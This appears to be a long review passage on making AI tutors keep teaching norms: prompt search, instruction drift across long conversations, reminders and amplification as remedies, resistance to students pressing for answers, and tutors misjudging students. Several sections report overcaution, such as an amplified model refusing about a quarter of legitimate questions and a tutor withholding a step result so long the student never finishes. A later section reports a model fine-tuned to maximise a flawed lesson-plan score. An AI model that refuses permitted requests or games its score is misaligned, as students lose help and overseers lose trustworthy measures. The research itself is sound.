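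The scores prompts get during the search can also be too high. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) repeated a search three times and tested the prompts on new topics. The new prompts beat the original each time, but they scored 0.034 to 0.160 lower on the new topics than on the examples used to select them. Most of the replies that got worse did so because the new prompt made the model more assertive, and it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

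Repeating a failed search may not help, because *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that failures depended systematically on the type of edit and the task. The starting prompt can also matter. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes a search that tuned two tutoring prompts on a single scenario with a frustrated student. The prompt that already told the tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous person improved more than the plain one. A teacher's view of good tutoring may therefore still shape the result, although one scenario is weak evidence.

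A searched prompt may also suit only the model it was made for. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternated prompt search with RL on a difficult fact-checking task and reached 22.9% accuracy, compared with 18.7% when the search was finished before RL began. In a related test, the trained model scored 21.2% with the prompt developed alongside it and 17.9% with one optimised for the original model. A school that changes models will probably need to repeat the search. A developer who can train a model may gain more by combining the two methods than by using only one.

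Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler form of automatic prompting with 359 high-school students. The system learned in simulation to choose among tutoring prompts according to the subject and the conversation so far, rather than to rewrite a prompt. In simulation it scored 0.694, against 0.647 and 0.640 for two fixed prompts. With the students, it shortened the longer conversations by about three turns without lowering the rated quality of the teaching.

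When the system always chose the prompt it rated best, students went on to an exercise in 19.1% of conversations, compared with 19.6% with the fixed prompt. A version that sometimes chose other prompts reached 28.1%. The prompt that looked best in simulation was evidently not always the best one for the students.

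## How prompted norms weaken in long conversations and under pressure

Lee, Shin and colleagues scored their searched prompts in dialogues of at most five turns, but a lesson can easily run to 20. Instruction drift is the weakening of an instruction's effect as a conversation grows longer. It matters most for hard limits, such as never stating the answer. If a tutor has a constant 1% chance of stating the answer in each reply, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 replies is 18%. If the chance per reply starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point each time, the overall chance is 70%.

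Drift affects small models. It also appeared in a 2026 test that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, where the models played students instead of tutors. The simplest remedy is to restate the instruction during the conversation, which works fairly well. Fine-tuning small models to resist students who press for the answer has had mixed results.

### Why an instruction loses its effect

A system prompt has a fixed length, so it makes up less of the model's input as the conversation grows. A 400-token prompt is half of the input when the dialogue is also 400 tokens long, but only 4.8% (400/8,400) when the dialogue reaches 8,000 tokens. To generate each new token, a model combines information from the earlier ones, giving each a weight, in a step called attention. If the model weighted all tokens equally, the prompt's share of its attention would also fall from 50% to 4.8%.

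Real attention is not uniform. The model computes a score s for each earlier token, depending on how relevant it is to the token being generated, and the weight is proportional to e^s. Training can therefore teach a model to give instructions a high weight. If each prompt token had 20 times the weight of a dialogue token, the prompt's share would be

(20 × 400) / (20 × 400 + number of dialogue tokens),

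which is 95% for a dialogue of 400 tokens and 50% for one of 8,000. The share still falls, but half of the attention remains on the prompt. A model also computes many sets of weights in parallel, and some of them may stay on the instructions however long the dialogue becomes.

Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested fading attention as a cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026).

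The model's earlier replies are also part of its input, and they work like the example dialogues a teacher might put in a prompt. If a tutor explains a step when it should have asked a question, that reply becomes an example that makes another explanation more likely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) lists compounding errors of this kind among the usual explanations for drift.

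A third possible cause is models' tendency to please the user, which comes from training on human preferences. Leins and colleagues cite evidence that models can agree with users more when they have more of the conversation as context. A student who keeps asking for the answer adds text that favours giving it, while the instruction against it stays the same length.

These causes should weaken a norm under different conditions. A shrinking share of attention would weaken it in any long conversation. Copying would weaken it only after the model has already broken it, and the tendency to please only when the student wants something the norm forbids. Most experiments allow all three to operate at once, so they can show how much a norm weakened but not why.

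### Spanish lessons at three levels

*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) tested whether a model prompted to tutor Spanish at a learner's CEFR level keeps to that level throughout a conversation. The study used four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion weights. In each dialogue, the same model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. Every dialogue began with the student saying "Hola" and lasted nine turns. Each model produced 30 dialogues at each of three levels (A1, B1 and C1), 360 in total.

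The three system prompts, written in English, differed only in the student's level. Each prompt named the level, called the student a beginner, intermediate or advanced learner, and quoted the official description of what such a learner can do. Each also told the tutor to hold a natural conversation, keep its grammar and vocabulary at that level, correct and explain mistakes, and write only in Spanish.

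Three of the models sometimes broke the last rule. Llama and Gemma added English translations, mostly for beginners, and Qwen occasionally switched to Chinese. A program checked every reply and had the model redo any that contained English or Chinese, so these breaches don't appear in the results.

The researchers measured difficulty by message length, the distance between grammatically linked words, how predictable the text was to another language model, and three readability formulas. The table gives the tutors' average scores over whole dialogues on the Fernández Huerta formula, which is based on syllables per word and words per sentence. Higher scores mean easier text.

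| Model | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 |

The prompts had a clear effect, since every model wrote harder text for more advanced learners. Average message length also rose, from 93–163 tokens at A1 to 238–266 at C1, depending on the model. But on the formula's scale, even the average C1 scores correspond to text for Spanish children of about 10 to 12. Some C1 messages from Llama and Gemma scored around 50, a level for teenagers, so these models could write harder Spanish than they usually did.

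Over the nine turns, messages at all three levels became longer and harder to read, and the gaps between the levels narrowed. One exception was Gemma, whose B1 messages suddenly became easier near the end. Sentence structure also converged for Llama and Qwen but followed no clear pattern for Gemma and Mistral. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan plot these changes, but their statistical tests compare only averages over whole dialogues, so the tests don't estimate how fast the gaps closed.

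They interpret the convergence as a return to the models' unconstrained behaviour. Even the C1 messages became harder, which this would explain only if the models' ordinary Spanish is harder than their C1 Spanish. That is possible, but the study did not include a tutor that was given no level for comparison. The general rise in difficulty may also have a simpler cause, since a conversation that opens with "Hola" begins with short, easy messages and then moves on to topics that need longer ones.

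The simulated student may have contributed as well. Its prompt made it a learner of Spanish without specifying a level, so it could write far better than a beginner. If it did, a tutor that responded with harder Spanish would have been adapting to its student, as a good teacher might. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the student could have influenced the tutor, but don't expect human students to change the result much, because other researchers found drift with real users' messages.

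The study is good evidence that small models from 2025 and earlier don't hold a level steadily with this kind of prompt. This drift would be hardest on real beginners, who may soon be unable to follow the messages as they grow longer and harder.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre and colleagues found that drift soon stops growing. They compared each model with GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and the same conversation so far. Their measure of the difference at turn t was

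D_t = Σ q_t(y) × log(q_t(y) / p_t(y)),

where q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a token y, p_t(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D_t is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B were tested on two tasks. In one, the models had to rewrite a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers with fixed goals who were shopping or booking flights. In both tasks, D_t went up and down but didn't grow steadily.

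Dongre and colleagues then fitted a line to the rewriting results:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so on average D_t stopped changing at 29.2/1.43, or about 20.4. They interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. However, a series that jumps at random around a fixed average would also give a b of about −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Their estimates of b without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, which is evidence that drift wasn't growing, but not that anything was pulling it back.

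A model may still follow its instructions poorly after its drift has levelled off. In the customer task, a model judge gave the three models average scores between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 for keeping to their goals and characters. GPT-4.1 also received the drifting conversation as input, so D_t would not have changed if GPT-4.1 drifted in the same way as the tested model.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions seem to. A tutor's A1 and C1 Spanish could grow more alike while each stayed as far from GPT-4.1's Spanish as before. Both studies used short conversations, so neither can show what happens in the twentieth reply of a lesson.

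### A longer test with models from 2026

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller downloadable models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four model judges who had not seen the student's instructions rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54.

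Without any remedy, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the judges found few signs of the prompted behaviour. Better models had evidently not eliminated drift, but the average covers all four models and doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 drifted.

Part of the fall may also be natural, because a student might describe losing focus in class and then talk about something else. An inattentive student is far from the orderly assistant that developers train a model to be. A tutor that withholds answers also departs from that default, so its norms may weaken in the same way. An encouraging tone is much closer to the default and may drift less.

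Leins and colleagues also tested several ways of correcting the drift. They inserted either a two-sentence reminder of the persona or the full prompt, on a fixed schedule or whenever the judges' scores had changed too much. In another version, a separate model compared each symptom's ratings with the first ones in the conversation and wrote a short correction for any symptoms that had drifted.

| Remedy | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
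|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full prompt, fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt, after detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, because no remedy could take effect earlier. Roughly 8 of the 20 points lost without a remedy had already been lost by then. A school should therefore repeat its instructions before a problem becomes visible. Detecting drift first gave no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, which is much simpler to run.

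The specific correction worked best by far, but the comparison favoured it because the model that wrote the corrections was given each symptom's ratings from the same judges who produced the final score. It could therefore correct exactly what the test measured. The idea still suits tutoring. A program could detect that a tutor had explained three times in a row and insert "ask the student to try the next step". The supervising program in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* already works similarly.

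Dongre and colleagues' reminders had smaller effects on their main measure. In the customer task, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. The judge's scores improved more, to between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, Llama 3.1 8B settled at a level of 17.6 with reminders, down from 20.4 without them, but Llama 3.1 70B settled slightly higher with reminders, at 15.7 rather than 14.8.

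### Amplifying the system prompt

Instead of repeating an instruction, software can strengthen its effect on each token. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice at every step, once with the chosen system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a score, z. The method then uses the combined score

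z_prompt + α × (z_prompt − z_default),

where α sets the strength of the amplification. If α is 0, the model behaves normally.

In an invented example, a tutor's next word is either "What", which begins a question, or "Area", which begins an explanation. Under the teaching prompt, "What" scores 2.0 and "Area" scores 1.5, so the tutor asks a question 62% of the time. Under the default prompt, "What" scores 1.0 and "Area" scores 2.0. With α at 1, the combined scores are 3.0 for "What" and 1.0 for "Area", and the probability of a question rises to 88%.

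Dong and colleagues tested the method on five downloadable models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, setting α to 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain in their table is 3.1 points, although they report 5.2 in the text. With α set to 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

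Their test of staying on topic is closer to a tutor's hard limits. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions in one field and refuse all others. Amplification with α at 1 raised the share of ordinary off-topic questions the model refused from 18% to 61%, but lowered the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 99% to 73%. A tutor that did the same would refuse about a quarter of its students' legitimate questions.

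Replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour (answering everything regardless of role) avoided most of this damage. With α at 3, the model refused 63% of ordinary off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. But it refused only 5% of the off-topic questions designed to get past the limit, so it would do little to stop a determined student.

The method roughly doubles the computing needed for each reply. It also requires access to the model's token scores, so in practice a school would have to use a downloadable model. Dong and colleagues tested only single requests, so their results don't show whether amplification prevents drift. Amplification can only magnify the difference that a prompt still makes, so doubling that difference will achieve little if a long conversation has almost erased it.

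### Training a model to keep following an instruction

*DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on to produce a similar effect without running the model twice. The add-on processes the instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal state as the model generates each token, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, the add-on has 20.6 million weights, and the model keeps 96% to 99% of its normal speed in the faster of two setups.

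Each test conversation had ten requests. The model had to work a given concept, such as superhero stories, into every answer, and two language models scored how well it did this on a scale from 0 to 2. The table compares three ways of specifying the concept once, at the start. The fine-tuned version learned to follow a line of text that names the concept.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
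| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| DIAL add-on | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

By the tenth turn, the prompted and fine-tuned models scored about the same as a model with no instruction (0.16). The add-on did better but still lost more than half of its initial effect. The add-on applies the instruction to every token, so its decline can't be fully explained by the model attending less to a prompt at the start.

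The sharp fall at the second turn may overstate how quickly prompts lose their effect. The prompt was in the user's first message instead of a system prompt, and could reasonably be read as applying only to the first request. The concepts also had nothing to do with the requests, whereas a norm about hints is relevant to nearly everything a student asks.

Much of the add-on's decline seems to come from training it only on single replies. When the researchers added one to four earlier turns of unrelated conversation to half of the training requests, its overall score, which also reflects fluency and how well the model answered the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original add-on's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. The fine-tuned version still lost the concept from the second turn on, even with the same change. Training on longer conversations can therefore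 reduce drift, but the result also depends on the training method.

Restating the instruction in every message worked better than the original add-on. At turn 10, the prompted model still scored 1.27 on the concept with the repeated instruction, compared with 0.69 with the add-on alone and 1.62 with both.

Repetition also works with any model and costs little. If software inserts a 400-token prompt before each reply after the first and then removes it, a 20-reply lesson needs 7,600 extra input tokens, or about 6 cents per student at the full November 2026 rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. But most of these tests concern personas and writing styles, so a school would still have to check that repetition preserves its own teaching norms.

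### Students who press for the answer

A norm can also fail because a student doesn't want the tutor to follow it. In *CoDAE*, Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025) tried to make small models more resistant to this pressure through fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrote the tutor's side of real homework conversations between students and a GPT-4-based tutor to guide students without giving the answer. The resulting set had 2,901 dialogues, more than half of them about economics.

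The researchers then made versions of the training data with extra dialogues in which students were unsure or tried to pressure the tutor, each with a suitable reply written by hand. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on each version. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt, with instructions to guide students without revealing the answer. Llama 3.3 70B graded the models' replies to 1,000 student queries and to a separate set of manipulative prompts.

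Each cell in the table gives a model's result before and after fine-tuning on the fullest version of the data.

| Model | Disclosed the answer | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Resisted manipulative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% → 51% | 4.13 → 3.04 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 28% | 3.89 → 4.05 | 100% → 99% |
| InternLM3 8B | 33% → 32% | 3.74 → 3.62 | 100% → 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% → 6% | 4.54 → 4.70 | 100% → 100% |

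Fine-tuning helped Gemma and Qwen a little, made almost no difference to how often InternLM disclosed the answer, and made Llama much worse. The other versions of the data also raised Llama's disclosure rate, to between 22% and 27%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra training disrupted teaching abilities that Llama already had. They conclude that the method brings consistent improvements across most models, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures, since helpfulness also fell for two of the four.

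The last column is weaker evidence about how the models handle students than it seems, because the manipulative prompts came from a general benchmark of attempts to make models misbehave. The original models already resisted all of these prompts, so fine-tuning could only match that result or lower it. InternLM did worst, at 67%, after training on the version that added only dialogues with pressure, so examples of resisting pressure evidently don't always make a model more resistant.

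The choice of model mattered more than the fine-tuning. With the prompt alone, Gemma disclosed the answer less often than any fine-tuned version of the other three models. All of these models are now old and small, and a stronger model may need such training less. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found that small prompted tutors often gave in to insistent students, and that tutors fine-tuned for teaching did no better. GPT-5 gave in less, and reasoning before replying helped.

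## Norms that call for judgement about the student

Norms such as "step in when the student is stuck" or "deal with the most important error first" require a judgement about what the student knows. A tutor can follow its instructions for a whole lesson, refuse every request for the answer and still teach badly because it gets that judgement wrong. In tests published in October 2026, four downloadable models often led students away from a method that would have worked. Software that chooses the tutor's next move can prevent some of these failures, but it needs its own rules or training to make the choice.

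### A stuck student and an unbroken rule

*AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) includes a conversation in which the tutor withholds the answer throughout, but the student never finds it. The tutor is GPT-4, as it was in January 2024, prompted to lead the student to the answer without revealing it. In the problem, Cody wins 49 tickets, spends 25 on a beanie and then wins 6 more.

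The simulated student doesn't know where to start. GPT-4 asks which operation would show how many tickets are left, then asks the student to subtract. A dozen messages later, it has the student taking away one ticket at a time, from 28 to 27 and from 27 to 26. GPT-4 sends 29 messages in all, and the student never reaches 30.

The questions are short and friendly, and they don't give away the solution. But the tutor kept simplifying the arithmetic, which was probably not the obstacle. A different tutor in the same study asked how many tickets Cody would have left after spending 25 of his 49, and the student answered 24 at once.

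Another result fits this pattern. On 45 of the harder problems, GPT-4 never revealed the final answer, but the student failed to reach it in about eight of them. LearnLM 2.0 Flash may have had the same weakness, since it very rarely leaked answers but raised the solve rate only slightly.

By the fifteenth message, a good tutor would probably have told the student that 49 − 25 is 24 and asked what to do next, giving away one step and leaving the other to the student. The rule "never give the answer" doesn't specify whether the result of a step counts as an answer, so a cautious model may treat it as one.

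The opposite habit, always helping, also fails some students. Zhang and colleagues used teachers' notes on real lessons to identify 738 moments that called for support and 260 that called for harder thinking. A tutor that always gave support would have chosen the right kind of move in about three quarters of these moments and held the student back in the rest.

### Advice that hardly depends on the student

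To make such judgements, a model must at least respond to information about the student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this by removing that information. They drew 75 short scenarios from sessions in which ten children, each helped by a parent, used Lynnette, a program that teaches children to solve linear equations step by step. For each scenario, a model had to suggest three messages the parent could send.

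The full prompt contained the child's correct steps, the child's incorrect steps, the next step Lynnette recommended, any hints already shown and the skills involved. Borchers and Shou made five more versions of each scenario, each missing one of these parts. Three models from 2024 (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o) answered all six versions, which gave 1,350 replies.

The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how much those numbers changed when a part was missing. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing part produced a statistically significant change. Llama3-70B's advice changed when the model was not given the child's errors (p = 0.035). This result may be due to chance, because 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

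The test could also have missed real adaptation. Its baseline came from pairing replies at random, and most random pairs concern different scenarios. Two replies about the same equation are usually more alike than two about different equations, so a model could sensibly adjust its advice to one child's mistake and still show no significant change. This would explain why the p-value was above 0.9 in 11 of the 15 tests. The study is therefore good evidence that removing the information caused no large, general shift in the advice, but weaker evidence that the models ignored it.

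The example replies are more informative. In one, a child didn't know how to remove the constant from 4x − 2 = 6, had already looked at several hints and was asking for help. Llama3-8B suggested that the parent ask what the child thought they should do next. This follows the norm of asking open questions, but it is useless to a child who has just said they don't know. GPT-4o suggested reminding the child that they can isolate the term with x by adding or subtracting before they divide.

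Yet an automatic classifier of tutoring quality rated Llama3-8B higher overall, approving 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors and 55% of GPT-4o's. Borchers and Shou consider GPT-4o too direct, and in another scenario it was. But a measure that favours open questions in every situation will reward a model for asking them whether or not they suit the student.

These models are now old. The 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested adapted much more when told to, but used a rather narrow set of moves.

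### A student on another valid route

Many problems have more than one solution, and a student may be halfway through one that the tutor didn't have in mind. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tests how tutors respond. It lists three working solutions to each of 150 programming problems: a brute-force one, a better one and the most efficient one. A simulated student proposed one of these solutions, and a model judge decided which solution the tutor's next reply led towards. The reply counted as supporting the student if it stayed with the student's method or gave advice that suited any method.

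The tutors were GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 12B. When the student had a sound idea, the tutors supported it in 34% to 59% of conversations. Asking "What's your current approach to the problem?" before giving any advice improved the results of three of the four models by 12 to 20 percentage points.

Cen and Sonkar also had the student propose a valid method for a wrong reason, so the tutor needed to correct the reason but keep the method. Llama did this worst when it asked about the approach first. It then supported the student's method only 28% of the time, compared with 46% when the student's reasoning was sound.

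In one conversation, the student must find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and proposes comparing each number with all the later ones. Llama calls this a good start, explains that it would be slow, and asks whether the student could store the numbers already seen. The system prompt tells Llama to be Socratic, to ask exactly one leading question, and not to give code or name the algorithm in its first response. Llama follows these rules but still replaces the student's plan with its own.

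Once a student has a working program, suggesting a faster method is usually good teaching. Cen and Sonkar scored tutors at this stage +1 for leading towards a more efficient solution, −1 for leading towards a less efficient one, and 0 otherwise. A tutor can evidently be good at following students but poor at extending their work. Qwen supported students' own methods most often but averaged only 0.09 to 0.17 on this score, while Llama averaged 0.36 to 0.58.

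The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on about 640 invented conversations in which the tutor supports the student's method and introduces a better one after the student finishes. They tested it on problems held out from training. In one version, the prompt also listed the three solutions during both training and testing.

| | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, solutions in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
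| Supports the method, sound reasoning | 51% | 61% | 57% |
| Supports the method, flawed reasoning | 42% | 60% | 62% |
| Moves to a better method, sound reasoning | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Moves to a better method, flawed reasoning | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning helped, but the tuned tutor still led students away from their own method in about 40% of conversations. Adding the list of solutions made little difference to that rate but a large difference afterwards, presumably because the tutor no longer had to work out the better method itself.

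The study can't show that the improvement required fine-tuning, because the untuned model received neither an instruction to work with the student's method nor the list of solutions. Adding both to its prompt would have been an easy comparison. GPT-OSS also wrote the training conversations and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the fine-tuned model imitates GPT-OSS's way of supporting students.

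### When the student needs no help

Sometimes a tutor should accept the student's answer and go on. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) describes a person working out the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a manuscript, including tax. The person gives the correct total, $270, in their first message. SocraticLM, a model fine-tuned for Socratic tutoring, replies that they seem to have left out the tax. The person gives the total twice more before SocraticLM accepts it.

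Pal and colleagues trace this habit to the training data. The people or models that wrote the tutor's replies could usually see the solution, and they wrote something for every turn. A model trained on such data learns to intervene confidently without the information that justified the intervention.

To measure whether an intervention is worthwhile, they define its value as

IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀),

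where x is the situation, a is a move such as a hint, a₀ is simply acknowledging the student's work, and μ is the student's average progress afterwards. A simulated student continues several times after each move, and a model judge scores the progress as 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose four continuations after a hint score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and four after an acknowledgement score 1, 1, 1 and 0. Both average 0.75, so the hint has a value of zero. In the tutoring data they examined, nearly half of the interventions had a value of zero or less.

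They then trained a separate model to choose among six moves, including accepting the answer, correcting the arithmetic and giving a conceptual hint. Training gave more weight to interventions with a higher value. In use, the software can subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every move except acceptance, so the tutor intervenes only when the case for it is clear enough. After the move is chosen, a language model writes the reply.

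The table compares this system with a tutor that had only a Socratic prompt. Each simulated student worked through an easy, a medium and a hard version of a maths problem, with 20 turns for all three.

| | Socratic prompt | DICE with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all three solved | 22% | 56% |
| Sessions with needless intervention | 88% | 3% |
| Sessions with a wrong final answer accepted | 8% | 0% |
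| Average turns used | 18.0 | 11.9 |

Much of the advantage comes from not wasting turns. On single problems, where turns were less scarce, the prompted tutor's students succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for students of the three DICE versions. The version with the fewest needless interventions still accepted 34% of incorrect responses. The zero in the table depends on a separate check of answers, and without that check the figure rose to 29%. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was an even smaller model, so these results are weak evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would question a correct answer.

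Researchers also disagree about what good teaching is. Pal and colleagues count any intervention after a correct answer as a fault, while Zhang and colleagues give credit for asking a student to explain a correct answer when the student is ready for more. A student who guessed needs that question, but one who has understood may only want to move on, as the human tutors on Eedi often decided. An intervention's value is judged by the student's next reply, so a question that helps only three turns later would get no credit.

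### The argument that rules can't be enough

Perczel and colleagues turn this kind of difficulty into a general argument against prompting. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Good teaching adapts to the learner, the setting and the student's goals.
2. These vary without limit, so nobody can list every situation in advance.
3. A prompt contains a finite number of instructions, and each covers only the situations its author had in mind.
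4. Where no instruction applies, the model falls back on its training, which favours complete answers and little friction.

If all four hold, a prompted model will teach badly in some situations no matter how long its prompt is. Perczel and colleagues conclude that developers should change the model's default behaviour by training it on real lessons.

Few teachers would dispute the first premise. The company's own lessons offer some support for the second. The researchers divided the sessions of 195 completed projects into 24,587 pieces of about five minutes and sorted them by activity. Building rapport took up to a quarter of the first session and up to a tenth of the last, and tutors kept returning to the project's goals until about halfway through. The fourth premise fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models helped too much when the prompt only asked for great tutoring.

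The third premise is the weak one, because a short instruction can cover cases that nobody has listed. For example, "Find out what the student has misunderstood before you correct anything" applies to errors its author has never seen, provided the model can recognise a misunderstanding. Strong models may already have much of the knowledge this requires, as the results of Abdulsalam and Aroyehun and of Zhang and colleagues suggest.

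This reply is limited because a model may contain knowledge and not use it. Llama surely contains the information that comparing every pair of numbers is a valid method, yet it redirected the student anyway. The dispute is then about how well a given model recognises a situation. Researchers can measure this, and it changes with each generation of models.

PolyPilot's failures are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem, because in some of them GPT-4 failed to follow norms that are easy to state in a prompt. Perczel and colleagues treat their six benchmarks only as rough indicators of good teaching, and concede that any model could "ace" them with written rules, such as always asking about a student's coding background before a coding project. A fine-tuned model's higher scores on these benchmarks therefore can't show that training captures something rules leave out.

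Fine-tuning faces a version of the same objection, because a set of dialogues is finite too, and a reward measures only what its designer thought to include. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) give an extreme example in *The learner who does not learn*. They built a score for how well a lesson plan suits a learner. Each plan had five activities, and for each activity the model chose the difficulty, the kind of task, the amount of support and two other features. Each choice was rated separately against a description of the learner, from −1 to 1, and the score was the average of these ratings.

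They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on plans that maximised this score. On the 30 cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro's original plans had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But thirty-one trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the original plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

The scoring caused this because it treated the learner as fixed, so the highest-scoring plan always repeated the same choices. Suppose close guidance scores 0.8 for a beginner and light coaching scores 0.3. A plan with close guidance in all five activities averages 0.8. A plan that switches to light coaching after three activities averages only 0.6, although it is better teaching, because the student is no longer a beginner by the fourth activity. The tuned model repeated its choices in every case, including 200 that were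 not in its training data. When choosing the kind of task, it gave all 200 of those learners repeated practice.

Ratings may also have fallen partly because the tuned model's explanations had become generic and hardly mentioned the learner. Real dialogues would not have this flaw, because human tutors change course as a student improves. But the case shows that we can't assume training avoids the problem of unforeseen situations. The rule was missing from the reward instead of the prompt, which would have made the omission harder for a teacher to notice.

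### Choosing the next move outside the prompt

In a third approach, the language model words the reply but doesn't choose the teaching move. In the simplest version, a program chooses the move by counting replies. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a tutor built on Gemini 3.5 Flash in which separate code checks the student's equation and counts the replies. For the first six replies, while the equation is wrong, the instructions tell the model to ask guiding questions and hold back the answer. After that, they tell it to state the correct equation and explain it. This prevents the model from losing count, but every student whose equation is still wrong has to wait the same six replies for the answer.

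Pal Chowdhury and colleagues built a fuller version, MWPTutor, for maths word problems. The language model first breaks a problem into steps, giving several routes if more than one works, and the program discards routes that contain a wrong calculation or end in the wrong answer. The tutor then follows a fixed sequence for each step. It asks what the next step should be. If the student can't say or gets it wrong, it asks a question that identifies the step, such as how many tickets are left. If that fails, it describes the calculation in words, up to three times, and then states the result.

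The program also checks each message before sending it. A question that identifies the step may not contain the step's result or words like "add" and "subtract". If it does, the model must rewrite it. Each stage has a limit, so a two-step problem can take at most about 14 exchanges. The tutor in the ticket problem needed six messages.

The researchers compared prompted GPT-4 with two versions of MWPTutor on the 45 harder problems. One version called GPT-4 during the lesson, and the other used messages GPT-4 had written beforehand, which a teacher could inspect.

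| | Prompted GPT-4 | MWPTutor, live | MWPTutor, prepared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reached the answer | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| Tutor revealed the final answer | 0% | 0% | 11% |

On 180 easier problems, all three were nearly perfect. The fixed sequence therefore mattered most where a free conversation could repeat itself without progress. It ensures that the conversation moves on when questions fail, without needing a rule for every kind of confusion.

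The sequence is also rigid. Human evaluators judged almost a third of the prepared version's hints redundant because they asked for something the student had just said. The live version, which had the last few messages in its input, did this in 12 of 88 hints. Like most of these tests, this one used a simulated student, so it couldn't measure whether needless questions bore real students.

MWPTutor reacts only to whether the student has the step right. *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (Puech, Macina and colleagues, 2025) presents StratL, a system that responds to more than correctness. A language model first labels the student's latest message, for example as a computational mistake, a reasoning mistake, a request for the solution or a sign of low confidence. A graph drawn by learning scientists then determines the tutor's next aims from those labels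 and the tutor's previous aims. Finally, the software adds a short instruction for each aim to the prompt, and GPT-4o writes the reply.

Puech and colleagues used StratL for productive failure, a method in which students explore an open problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. In one problem, students must invent a way to measure how consistent a footballer's scoring is. The tutor gives hints when a student is stuck and deepens the task when a student shows understanding, for instance by asking them to express an intuition mathematically. Students may fail to reach the best solution, so a tutor like MWPTutor, which states the next step after a few failed attempts, would break the norm.

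The researchers compared StratL with three simpler tutors: one with no aims in its prompt, one that always asked for the next step, and one in which a language model chose the aims. In tests with simulated students and with 17 high-school students in Singapore, they found that StratL made GPT-4o follow the productive failure method without harming other qualities of its replies. The evidence is about how faithfully the tutor followed the method. A trial with 17 students working on two problems is too small to settle whether StratL helped them learn more.

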